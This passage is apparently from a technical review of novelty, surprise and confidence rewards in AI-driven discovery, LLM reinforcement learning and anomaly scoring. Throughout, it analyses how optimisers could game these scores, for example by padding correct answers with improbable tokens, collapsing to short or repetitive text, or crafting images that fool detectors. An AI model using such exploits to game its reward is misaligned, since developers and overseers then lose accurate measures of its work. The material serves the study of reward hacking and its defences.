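In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues revised the scoring. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the reward grows with the size of the change in belief. They also explained why they use a formula to combine the model's answers from before and after it sees the evidence. GPT-4o began with an average belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if it had held no prior view. The formula gives 0.74, but that is still a drop of 0.22 after inconclusive evidence, and the revised scoring rewards a change of that size. A search could therefore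 gain reward by running inconclusive experiments on claims the model firmly believes, though nobody has reported this.

### Surprises that earlier findings implied

The original system always takes the "before" belief from the language model's training and never updates it with what the search finds, so it can reward the same discovery more than once. Suppose the model rates it likely that fish evolve fastest in large rivers, but the data show that they evolve fastest in small ones. This result is a real surprise and earns the reward, but the same finding for South American rivers, or for one family of fish, may earn it again.

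In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026), Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues measured how often this happens. For runs of 200 hypotheses in five domains, they measured the "before" belief again after showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings. They counted a surprise whenever belief changed by at least 0.3. The average number of surprises per run fell from 85.1 to 53.3, and they describe the lost 37.5% as spurious.

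This is a net figure. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises, about 45 per run, but also created about 14 new ones by pointing the model towards the wrong answer. The estimate also depends on how well the model uses the text it is given. The health example suggests that language models can give too much weight to evidence they are given, so some of the removed surprises may have been genuine.

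Experts gave somewhat lower figures. The researchers showed specialists in neuroscience and social science a set of hypotheses, each with the five most similar earlier findings. Of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, the experts judged earlier findings relevant to 29.54% in neuroscience (13 of 44) and 25% in social science (8 of 32). Agarwal and colleagues describe these hypotheses as substantially implied by earlier discoveries. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the weaker claim that the experts found the earlier evidence informative. The samples are small, and the paper does not yet describe the study in detail. Still, the judgments of both the experts and the model suggest that a substantial share of the credit was repeated.

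### Correcting the reward and changing the search

Agarwal and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding only changes from the updated belief. The search then tested different hypotheses, but it found almost the same number of surprises that remained after the correction.

The design of the search suggests why. The search receives the reward only after testing a hypothesis, and the reward affects which branch it visits next. After choosing a branch, the original system picked at random from hypotheses the language model had already proposed there. If most of those were variations on earlier findings, a better reward could not add new ones.

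The researchers then changed how the search picks a hypothesis, in three ways:

- It discards a candidate if the earlier findings shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since the result is then probably predictable.
- Among the remaining candidates, it prefers the one least similar to hypotheses it has already tested.
- It removes near-duplicates during the search, whereas the original system removed them only at the end.

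With 500 hypotheses per run, the full method found 30.63% more surprises that survived the correction, or about 41 extra. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of this gain. The new search did about as well with the old reward as with the new one, so the improvement came almost entirely from the choice of hypotheses.

The evaluation somewhat favours the new method, because the filter and the final count both use the same model with the same kind of evidence. A hypothesis that this model wrongly labels as new can pass the filter and be included in the count. The paper reports no human ratings of what the improved search found. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears.

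### Inflation without gaming

The count can rise without any part of AutoDiscovery being designed to exploit the flaw. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the reward does not train it. The instructions for proposing experiments call for creative and interesting ideas that do not repeat earlier ones, and they do not mention the scoring rule.

Ordinary selection by the search formula can still concentrate tests where the score is wrong. Suppose C is 1 and two branches have had ten tests each. The first has received six rewards, four of them for variations on one finding, and the second has received two. Without those four, the branches would have two rewards each. With them counted, the search gives the first branch 25 more tests before returning to the second, if the first keeps receiving rewards at the same rate.

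The failed correction suggests that selection by reward is only part of the cause. The language model generates each proposal from the history of its branch, so it tends to produce related ideas whatever the reward, and the scorer rates them as new. A scorer that accounted for earlier results would stop rewarding these findings, whereas a noisy television stays unpredictable however much the agent learns.

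### Bonuses for improbable reasoning

A language model can also supply a novelty reward for its own writing. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems, which can make a model settle early on a few familiar approaches. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability.

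They first tried counting similar answers, in the spirit of the exploration bonuses for Atari games. But when they converted whole answers into short codes, most fell into the same few groups, so the counts revealed little. They then used the average surprisal of the T tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens).

Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus might lead the model to write improbable but poor or inaccurate answers, which they call reward hacking. They therefore cap it. If r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the total reward is

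r + ω × min(|r|/3, B),

where the weight ω falls during training. If ω is 1, a wrong answer can score at most −0.67 and a correct one at least 1, so no amount of strangeness makes a wrong answer better than a correct one. The bonus also stops growing once B reaches 1/3, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 72%. Gibberish therefore earns no more than a mildly unusual answer.

The cap on the bonus is less effective when every answer is wrong. The training method, GRPO, scores each of eight answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight are wrong, and seven have a bonus of 0.1 while one has the maximum of 0.33, that one scores about 2.65. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same score without any bonus. Training would therefore push the model towards the wrong answer with the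 largest bonus. Shrinking all the bonuses in proportion would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. This is an inference from the published formulas, and it would not apply if the training code skipped questions with no correct answers.

With the bonus, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 50.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2% without it. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. When the researchers kept ω constant, the average was again 48.2% and the variety of the model's output kept fluctuating. They report no run that ended in gibberish, so their warning describes a risk rather than an observed exploit.

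Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, instead give the bonus only to correct answers. They measure surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the standard of novelty doesn't drift as the model changes. They score each answer by the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens, because answers can run to about 25,000 tokens and most of those are predictable. They then compare each correct answer's score with those of the other correct answers to the same problem, limit the difference to two standard deviations either way, and multiply the number of standard deviations by 0.1, which gives a bonus between −0.2 and 0.2.

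They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 36 with the bonus and 29 without it, but success on a single attempt barely changed, at 3.2% against 2.8%. Ordinary training had made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and abandon failed approaches 80% less often, and the bonus partly or fully restored these behaviors. Accuracy on a bridge-building puzzle was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it, while accuracy improved on two of the other three puzzles.

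Requiring a correct answer blocks the simplest exploit, which is to write improbable nonsense, but an agent could still put nonsense inside a correct solution. A hundred strange tokens make up only 0.4% of a 25,000-token answer but could determine its whole novelty score, and the check on the final answer would not detect them. Because the bonus compares answers with one another, being stranger than the rest would always earn some reward. A small penalty for departing from the frozen model discourages this. Maniparambil and colleagues do not report such padding, but their training lasted at most 70 steps, so a longer run would be a better test.

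### Confidence as the reward

Other researchers instead reward models for confidence. This needs no answer key, so it is useful when correct answers are hard to obtain or unknown. One such reward is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is the negative of B in CDE. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and is more confident when it is right. It may eventually cause overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning.

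*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared several of these rewards. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The collapse took a different form depending on the reward, and it came after about 1,000 training steps even in the most stable settings. The middle column of the table is inferred from the formulas.

| Reward | Easy way to raise it | What happened |
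|---|---|---|
| Product of all token probabilities | Write fewer tokens | Answers became very short |
| Low entropy at each token | Repeat text, so that the next token is obvious | Answers became repetitive |
| Distance of each prediction from a uniform guess | Make every prediction more certain | Gradual decline |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's own answers | Give the same answer every time | Gradual decline |

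The first row follows from multiplying the token probabilities. A 200-token solution in which each token has a probability of 0.95 earns about 0.000035. A three-token reply in which each token has a probability of 0.7 earns 0.34, nearly 10,000 times as much, whether or not it answers the question.

Majority voting compares separate attempts, but training on it can still reinforce a wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, training pushes it towards giving that answer every time. He et al. similarly conclude that all these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when those preferences are mostly correct.

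With many training problems, the outcome can be worse than a separate error on each. The model may end up giving the same answer to every problem, with perfect agreement and falling accuracy. He and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 problems, but saw reward hacking consistently with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers. The model's leaning on problem i is

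zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a leaning shared by all the problems, and λ is how strongly v affects each one. With three sampled answers per problem, the majority reward moves the leaning by an average of

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of the first answer. This always favours whichever answer is already more likely. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, while v collects a contribution from every problem. A larger N therefore makes individual problems settle more slowly and gives a small shared leaning more time to grow. It can grow while the problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79.

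In Ding's simulations, collapse began once λ²N ln(F*/F₀) passed about 2.6, where F₀ is the initial push and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. If λ is 0.2 and the preferred answers start with a probability of 0.62, collapse begins when N, the number of problems, reaches about 120. Doubling λ lowers that number to about 30. In a small neural network, removing the shared leaning prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers varied, the network collapsed into a different shared form, and accuracy still suffered.

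Repetitive text resembles the motionless robot arms trained with VIPER, because repetition makes the next token easy to predict, just as stillness makes the next frame easy to predict. Very short text has no close equivalent in VIPER, because a robot that holds still does not shorten its video.

Confidence rewards are also easier to exploit than VIPER's frozen scorer, because the model being trained usually computes its own score. The same sentence can receive a higher reward later in training just because training has made it more probable.

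## Corrections to the score and whether they survive optimisation

VIPER's exploration bonus and CDE's cap limit what an agent can gain from errors in the underlying score, while other researchers have tried to correct the score itself. Most of them wanted better detectors of unfamiliar images, so they tested their corrections on fixed collections of pictures. A fixed attack designed without the correction in mind is a harder test. The hardest is a search that optimises the corrected score, as a rewarded agent would. The last two tests can give very different results. Uesato and colleagues' likelihood cut-off caught nearly all attacks designed without regard to it but none designed to get past it.

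The table shows which tests each correction has faced in the papers discussed below.

| Correction | Fixed data | Fixed attack | Search against the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a compressor's code length | Yes | Changed contrast | No |
| Subtract a background model's log-likelihood | Yes | No | No |
| Require a typical surprisal | Yes | Changed contrast | No |
| Penalise disagreement between models | Yes | One-step attack on the likelihood | No |
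| Train the model on attacked pictures | Yes | No | Only attacks that lower the likelihood |
| Penalise unfamiliar answers | Yes | No | Only choosing the best of 512 answers |

### Subtracting a compressor's code length

Serrà and colleagues turned their finding about compressed size into a correction. They subtract the size of the losslessly compressed image, L(x), from the model's surprisal:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

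with both terms in bits per dimension. A high S means that the image is unfamiliar. The idea is that a general-purpose compressor handles any simple image cheaply, while the model should beat the compressor only on pictures like its training data. A plain grey square costs the 2018 Glow 0.589 bits per dimension and costs a compressor almost nothing, so its S is about 0.6. A familiar photograph should have a negative S, so the grey square now counts as the less familiar of the two.

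On fixed data the gain can be large. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 8.3% to 95.0% against house numbers and from 2.4% to 100% against flat colours. Results were worse for subtler differences. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose only from 52.6% to 53.5% against CIFAR-100, and fell from 64.2% to 58.9% against small ImageNet pictures. The choice of compressor also matters. A Glow trained on clothing told digits from clothing with an AUROC of 99.7% using FLIF, 84.1% using PNG and 49.3% using JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

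Zhang, Liu and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who blamed estimation error) got a weaker result when they applied the correction to a published Glow model. Their 2020 paper, *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, reports 80.7% against house numbers, compared with the 95.0% that Serrà and colleagues reported. Serrà and colleagues had slightly modified their Glow, but nobody has explained why that should matter.

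An agent rewarded for familiar observations would receive −S, the number of bits by which the model beats the compressor. Blank walls would no longer score well, but cluttered scenes might. Suppose the model needs 10% fewer bits than the compressor on every kind of photograph. A plain scene that compresses to 4 bits per dimension then earns 0.4, and a cluttered one that compresses to 6 earns 0.6, regardless of which is familiar. The retest found a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the AUROC against ImageNet photographs was 16.5%, so in about five pairs out of six the corrected score rated the unfamiliar photograph as more familiar than a face. For a Glow trained on house numbers and tested against CIFAR-10 pictures, the AUROC was 43.8%, although raw likelihood handles that comparison correctly.

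An agent rewarded for novelty instead receives S, so it should look for patterns that a compressor handles well and the model does not. One example is a 32 by 32 picture whose top four rows are random pixels, repeated down to the bottom. PNG can copy exact repeats, so it stores only the first eighth of the picture, which takes about 1.1 bits per dimension averaged over the whole picture. The 2018 Glow needed about 15.8 for random pixels and would probably not detect the repetition. S is then about 14.7, against about 7.8 for fresh static, which PNG cannot compress below 8 bits. This loophole is an inference. A camera's own noise would spoil the exact repeats, but a program that draws its own pictures could produce them easily.

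An agent rewarded for the corrected score, S, would also have a reason to watch fresh static on a television, because the score still separates noise from photographs perfectly, as a detector should.

### Subtracting a background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an autoregressive model on DNA from known bacterial species. Its likelihoods hardly separated those species from newly discovered ones, with an AUROC of 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters in a sequence that were G or C. That share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unfamiliar species can by chance have one that raises its likelihood.

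They treat each input as a mixture of background, such as overall letter frequencies, and meaningful content, such as short patterns typical of a species. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is the product of one term for each. Their score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is a background model with the same architecture as p. To train p₀, they corrupt the training data by replacing each letter or pixel value at random with a probability of usually 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the meaningful patterns and leaves the general statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the meaningful content affects the score.

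Serrà and colleagues interpret their correction as a ratio of this kind, with the compressor as the background model. In their comparison, they list Ren and colleagues' results as 91.2% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 99.7% for clothing against digits. Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate using unfamiliar data that was not in the final test. For the house-number experiment, they used grey versions of CIFAR-10 pictures. A designer who cannot guess what an agent will find has less suitable data for choosing the rate.

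The ratio may also reward an agent for including as many characteristic patterns as possible. Suppose a six-letter pattern starts at a given position with probability 1/50 under the main model and 1/4,096 under the background model. Each copy then adds about 6.4 bits to the score. A real sequence of 240 letters with two copies gains about 13 bits from them, while a sequence made entirely of copies gains about 254. A good autoregressive model might learn that the pattern rarely repeats, which would reduce the gain. But such sequences are absent from the training data, so training does little to make the model's probabilities for them accurate.

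### Requiring a typical surprisal

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M inputs and accepts them if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the model's entropy. In practice, they estimate H by the average surprisal of the training data. To set ε, they draw 50 random batches from familiar data that the model has not trained on, and choose a threshold that about 99% of such batches would pass.

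With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of familiar batches. It was much weaker where the likelihoods overlapped, rejecting only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 pictures. With a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average surprisal of CIFAR-10 pictures was even closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no threshold could have worked.

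A reward based on this test might be minus the distance between an observation's surprisal and H. In the coin example, this removes the incentive to produce only heads, since the surprisal of 1,000 heads is 234 bits away from H. But because the test checks only one number, an agent can satisfy it in many ways. For example, 600 heads followed by 400 tails have exactly the right surprisal, even though they clearly don't look like ordinary coin tosses.

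For the 2018 Glow model, the target is the training average of 3.39 bits per dimension. A grey picture scores 0.589 and random pixels score 15.773. If the bits for each region simply add up, a grey picture with static over 18% of its area hits the target. An agent scored on batches could put the grey and the static in separate frames. Thirteen grey frames and three frames of static average 3.44, which is closer to the target than new CIFAR-10 photographs, at 3.46.

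Another version of the test uses the hidden code z that a flow assigns to a picture. Codes for familiar data should lie at a distance of about √d from the centre, where d is the number of values in the code. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the codes of unfamiliar pictures to exactly that distance and turned them back into pictures, which looked much like the originals. An agent that controls the pixels could therefore pass this test while showing almost the same picture as before.

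### Doubling the contrast

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler manipulation that needs no access to the model's internals. They doubled the contrast of the house-number images. More varied pixels are less probable under the model, so the likelihoods fell until their distribution matched that of CIFAR-10 photographs. Raw likelihood then no longer separated the two datasets.

The typicality test did worse than guessing. The table shows AUROCs for batches of five pictures, and the last column is for a test that Zhang and colleagues propose instead.

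| Glow trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Typicality test, normal contrast | Typicality test, changed contrast | New test, changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers, contrast × 2 | 98.6% | 33.5% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers, contrast × 1.8 | 78.7% | 3.5% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10, contrast × 0.12 | 100% | 31.6% | 97.0% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the manipulated pictures usually looked more typical than genuine new ones. Larger batches made this worse. The first result fell from 33.5% to 27.2% when the batch size rose from five pictures to ten, probably because averaging removed the random variation that had hidden how close the manipulated pictures were to the target. The researchers warn that the results for faces may be unfair to the typicality test, because their Glow model did not fit new faces well.

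This is still a fixed attack, since the researchers chose the contrast. But contrast is a single setting that an agent could often change with a lamp or a camera's exposure. If the reward rises as surprisal approaches the target, the agent should quickly find the right contrast by trial and error. An agent rewarded for raw likelihood has no reason to raise the contrast, because that lowers its reward.

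Zhang and colleagues say that changing the contrast affects likelihood ratios too. Their evidence comes from the compressor correction, which they treat as representative of the whole family. They did not test the method of Ren and colleagues. The evidence is mixed. For the Glow model trained on house numbers, reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 pictures to 12% raised the AUROC of the corrected score S from 43.8% to 75.3%, which made the pictures easier to detect. However, an agent could raise the contrast of a low-contrast scene to make it look more familiar.

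Zhang and colleagues' test splits each hidden code into pieces, fits a bell curve to the pieces and measures its KL divergence from the standard bell curve that the flow uses. Changing a picture's contrast may give it the right likelihood, but it leaves unusual correlations in the code. The test is weaker on single pictures, with an AUROC of 82.6% for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers and 54.1% for telling it from CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that someone could construct codes with any distribution and turn them into pictures, but point out that this would not necessarily defeat the test.

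The model's own samples are an obvious choice for such an attack because they come from the model's distribution and should pass any test of whether an input fits it. Zhang and colleagues report that their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, does not generate meaningful pictures. If an agent could display those samples, they would score as familiar while showing nothing recognisable.

### Asking several models

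Choi and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and combined their log-likelihoods in a score called WAIC, after the Watanabe-Akaike Information Criterion:

WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

with both taken over the five models. An input on which the models disagree loses points. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 7.5% to 100%, and against celebrity faces from 75.6% to 99.7%. Upside-down photographs stayed at about 50%.

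Choi and colleagues were surprised that WAIC worked, because their own argument implied that it should not. They fitted several Gaussians to samples from one high-dimensional Gaussian and found that WAIC, like likelihood, was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. They suggest that WAIC worked on images of house numbers because the likelihoods of those images are very sensitive to how each model was initialised.

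Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. With five of their own Glow models, the house numbers' WAIC scores overlapped with the photographs' or were higher. They tested the two training differences they knew of, and neither explained the discrepancy.

The WAIC formula may be part of the trouble, since it subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one and so depends on the units. The 2018 Glow scored house numbers about 2,290 nats per picture higher than photographs, on average. If the five models agree on photographs but their scores for house numbers have a standard deviation of 48 nats, or only 0.02 bits per dimension, the variance term cancels the whole gap. If the formula is computed in bits per dimension instead, the penalty is about 0.0005 against a gap of 1.07, so it has almost no effect. It is a guess that this explains the failed replication, but a score so sensitive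 to small disagreements could easily change from one set of models to another.

Choi and colleagues also tested WAIC against an attack that changed inputs to variational autoencoders with one gradient step to raise the inputs' likelihood. Raw likelihood then had an AUROC of about 0% and WAIC had 100%. The attack ignored the variance term in WAIC, though, and an attacker could include it in the search, as Uesato and colleagues did with PixelCNN's surprisal.

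An ensemble can remove only the errors that its members do not share, so an agent optimising WAIC would look for inputs that all five models overrate by the same amount. There are probably many, since Lu and colleagues found that quite different models share the preference for simple pictures.

### Training on attacked pictures

Pope and colleagues changed the model's training instead of the score's formula. In hybrid adversarial training, half of each batch is ordinary pictures and half is pictures that a search has altered to make them as improbable as possible. This raised Glow's average surprisal on clean CIFAR-10 pictures only from 3.4 to 3.6 bits per dimension. Under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, average surprisal was 5.9 with hybrid training and two million with ordinary training. The two million figure is uncertain because the ordinary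 model's likelihoods became unstable under attacks that strong. Training on altered pictures alone gave similar protection but raised the surprisal of clean pictures to 4.7.

In the simplest case, where the data follow a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, adversarial training protects the model by increasing its variance. Each round leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by a number slightly above 1. Once the variance has doubled, a given attack lowers the log-likelihood by half as much as before, but the model also fits clean data worse. For 3,072 dimensions, the loss is about 297 nats per picture, or 0.14 bits per dimension.

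The hardened Glow was tested on somewhat stronger attacks than it was trained on. Training used ten search steps, while the tests used 32 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on bedroom photographs. The bedroom model was also tested on changes of up to 32 levels per pixel value, four times the training limit, and its surprisal rose from 2.9 to 8.1. The search apparently used the hardened model's own gradients, so this does test the model against an optimiser that adapts to it, but only within narrow limits.

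An agent rewarded for surprise can still gain considerably. The difference between 3.6 and 5.9 bits per dimension is about 7,000 bits per picture, roughly twice the gap between house numbers and photographs in the 2018 Glow model.

All of these attacks lowered the likelihood of real pictures. Pope and colleagues also used an attack that made random pixels look probable, but they report no result for it against the hardened model. They also did not test the kind of unrestricted search that produced cartoons and blank images from diffusion models. In the Gaussian case, doubling the variance reduces the central grey image's advantage over a typical sample from 1,536 nats to 768, but the grey image still scores highest. This kind of hardening therefore helps against an agent that makes familiar things look surprising, but helps much less against one that looks for blank walls.

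### Updating and combining scorers

Adversarial training is one way to update a scorer on what an optimiser finds. The designer could instead retrain the scorer on whatever the agent has been exploiting. As with any scorer that keeps learning, this reduces the reward an exploit earns if the agent is rewarded for novelty, but increases it if the agent is rewarded for likelihood.

With a likelihood ratio, the designer can penalise familiar-looking exploits by adding them to the background model's training data. Suppose a particular grey frame takes 1,800 bits to encode under the main model and 2,300 under the background model, so its log-likelihood ratio is +500 bits. If exact copies of that frame then make up a tenth of the background model's training data and the model learns this frequency, the frame takes only about 3 bits to encode under the background model, and the ratio falls to about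 −1,797 bits.

The agent can then try a different shade of grey, or a blurred view, and the designer has to repeat the process. Choi and colleagues object to detectors trained on known anomalies for a related reason, that nobody can list the anomalies in advance when an adversary produces them. None of these papers reports a contest between agent and scorer that lasted long enough to show whether the agent runs out of exploits.

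Combining different scores can close particular loopholes. The grey picture with static over 18% of its area passes the typicality test, but a compressor encodes it in about 1.5 bits per dimension, while the model needs 3.4. Its S is therefore about 1.9, well above zero, so the compressor correction would reject it. Passing both tests at once is harder for an agent than passing one, but the attack on the classifier and PixelCNN together succeeded at a similar task.

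Combining compressors can also create new loopholes. Serrà and colleagues tried compressing each picture with several programs and using the smallest file. This made little difference in their tests, because FLIF almost always produced the smallest file. For an agent rewarded for −S, using the smallest file is safer, since a pattern earns a high reward only if none of the programs can compress it well. For an agent rewarded for S, it is riskier, because repeated static earns a high novelty score if any one of the programs can copy repeats.

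### Pessimism about unfamiliar inputs

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and subtract a penalty where it is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers, a learned reward model scores them and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Accuracy often rises with N at first and then falls, as the program starts to select answers whose high scores come from errors in the reward model.

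Their penalty is random network distillation with the sign reversed. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features, T, on typical answers. Its prediction, P, should be poor on unusual answers, so they use

corrected reward = reward − λ × ‖P − T‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained the small network only on answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then froze it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning.

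| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, at the best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model alone, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the penalty, extra sampling on GSM8K improved results instead of worsening them. On the other two sets, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing ordinary-looking answers, and the reward model was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that giving it any weight made results worse.

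In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer had also ignored the required format, which may be what made it look unfamiliar. The penalty might have been much smaller for a wrong answer in the usual format.

The penalty depends on the small network predicting the features of unfamiliar answers poorly. Versions that predicted features more accurately were worse at preventing the decline, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network, as in the original method, raised accuracy at N = 512 to at most 74.9%.

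Unlike most of the image corrections, this one was tested by selecting answers on the corrected score. But best-of-N is a weak optimiser. Choosing among 512 answers can make any given answer at most 512 times as likely, so an exploit that the language model writes once in a million attempts would still appear less than 0.06% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes rewarded answers more common and the increases compound. Yu and colleagues did not train a language model against their penalty, and one trained that way might learn to write wrong answers that look completely ordinary.
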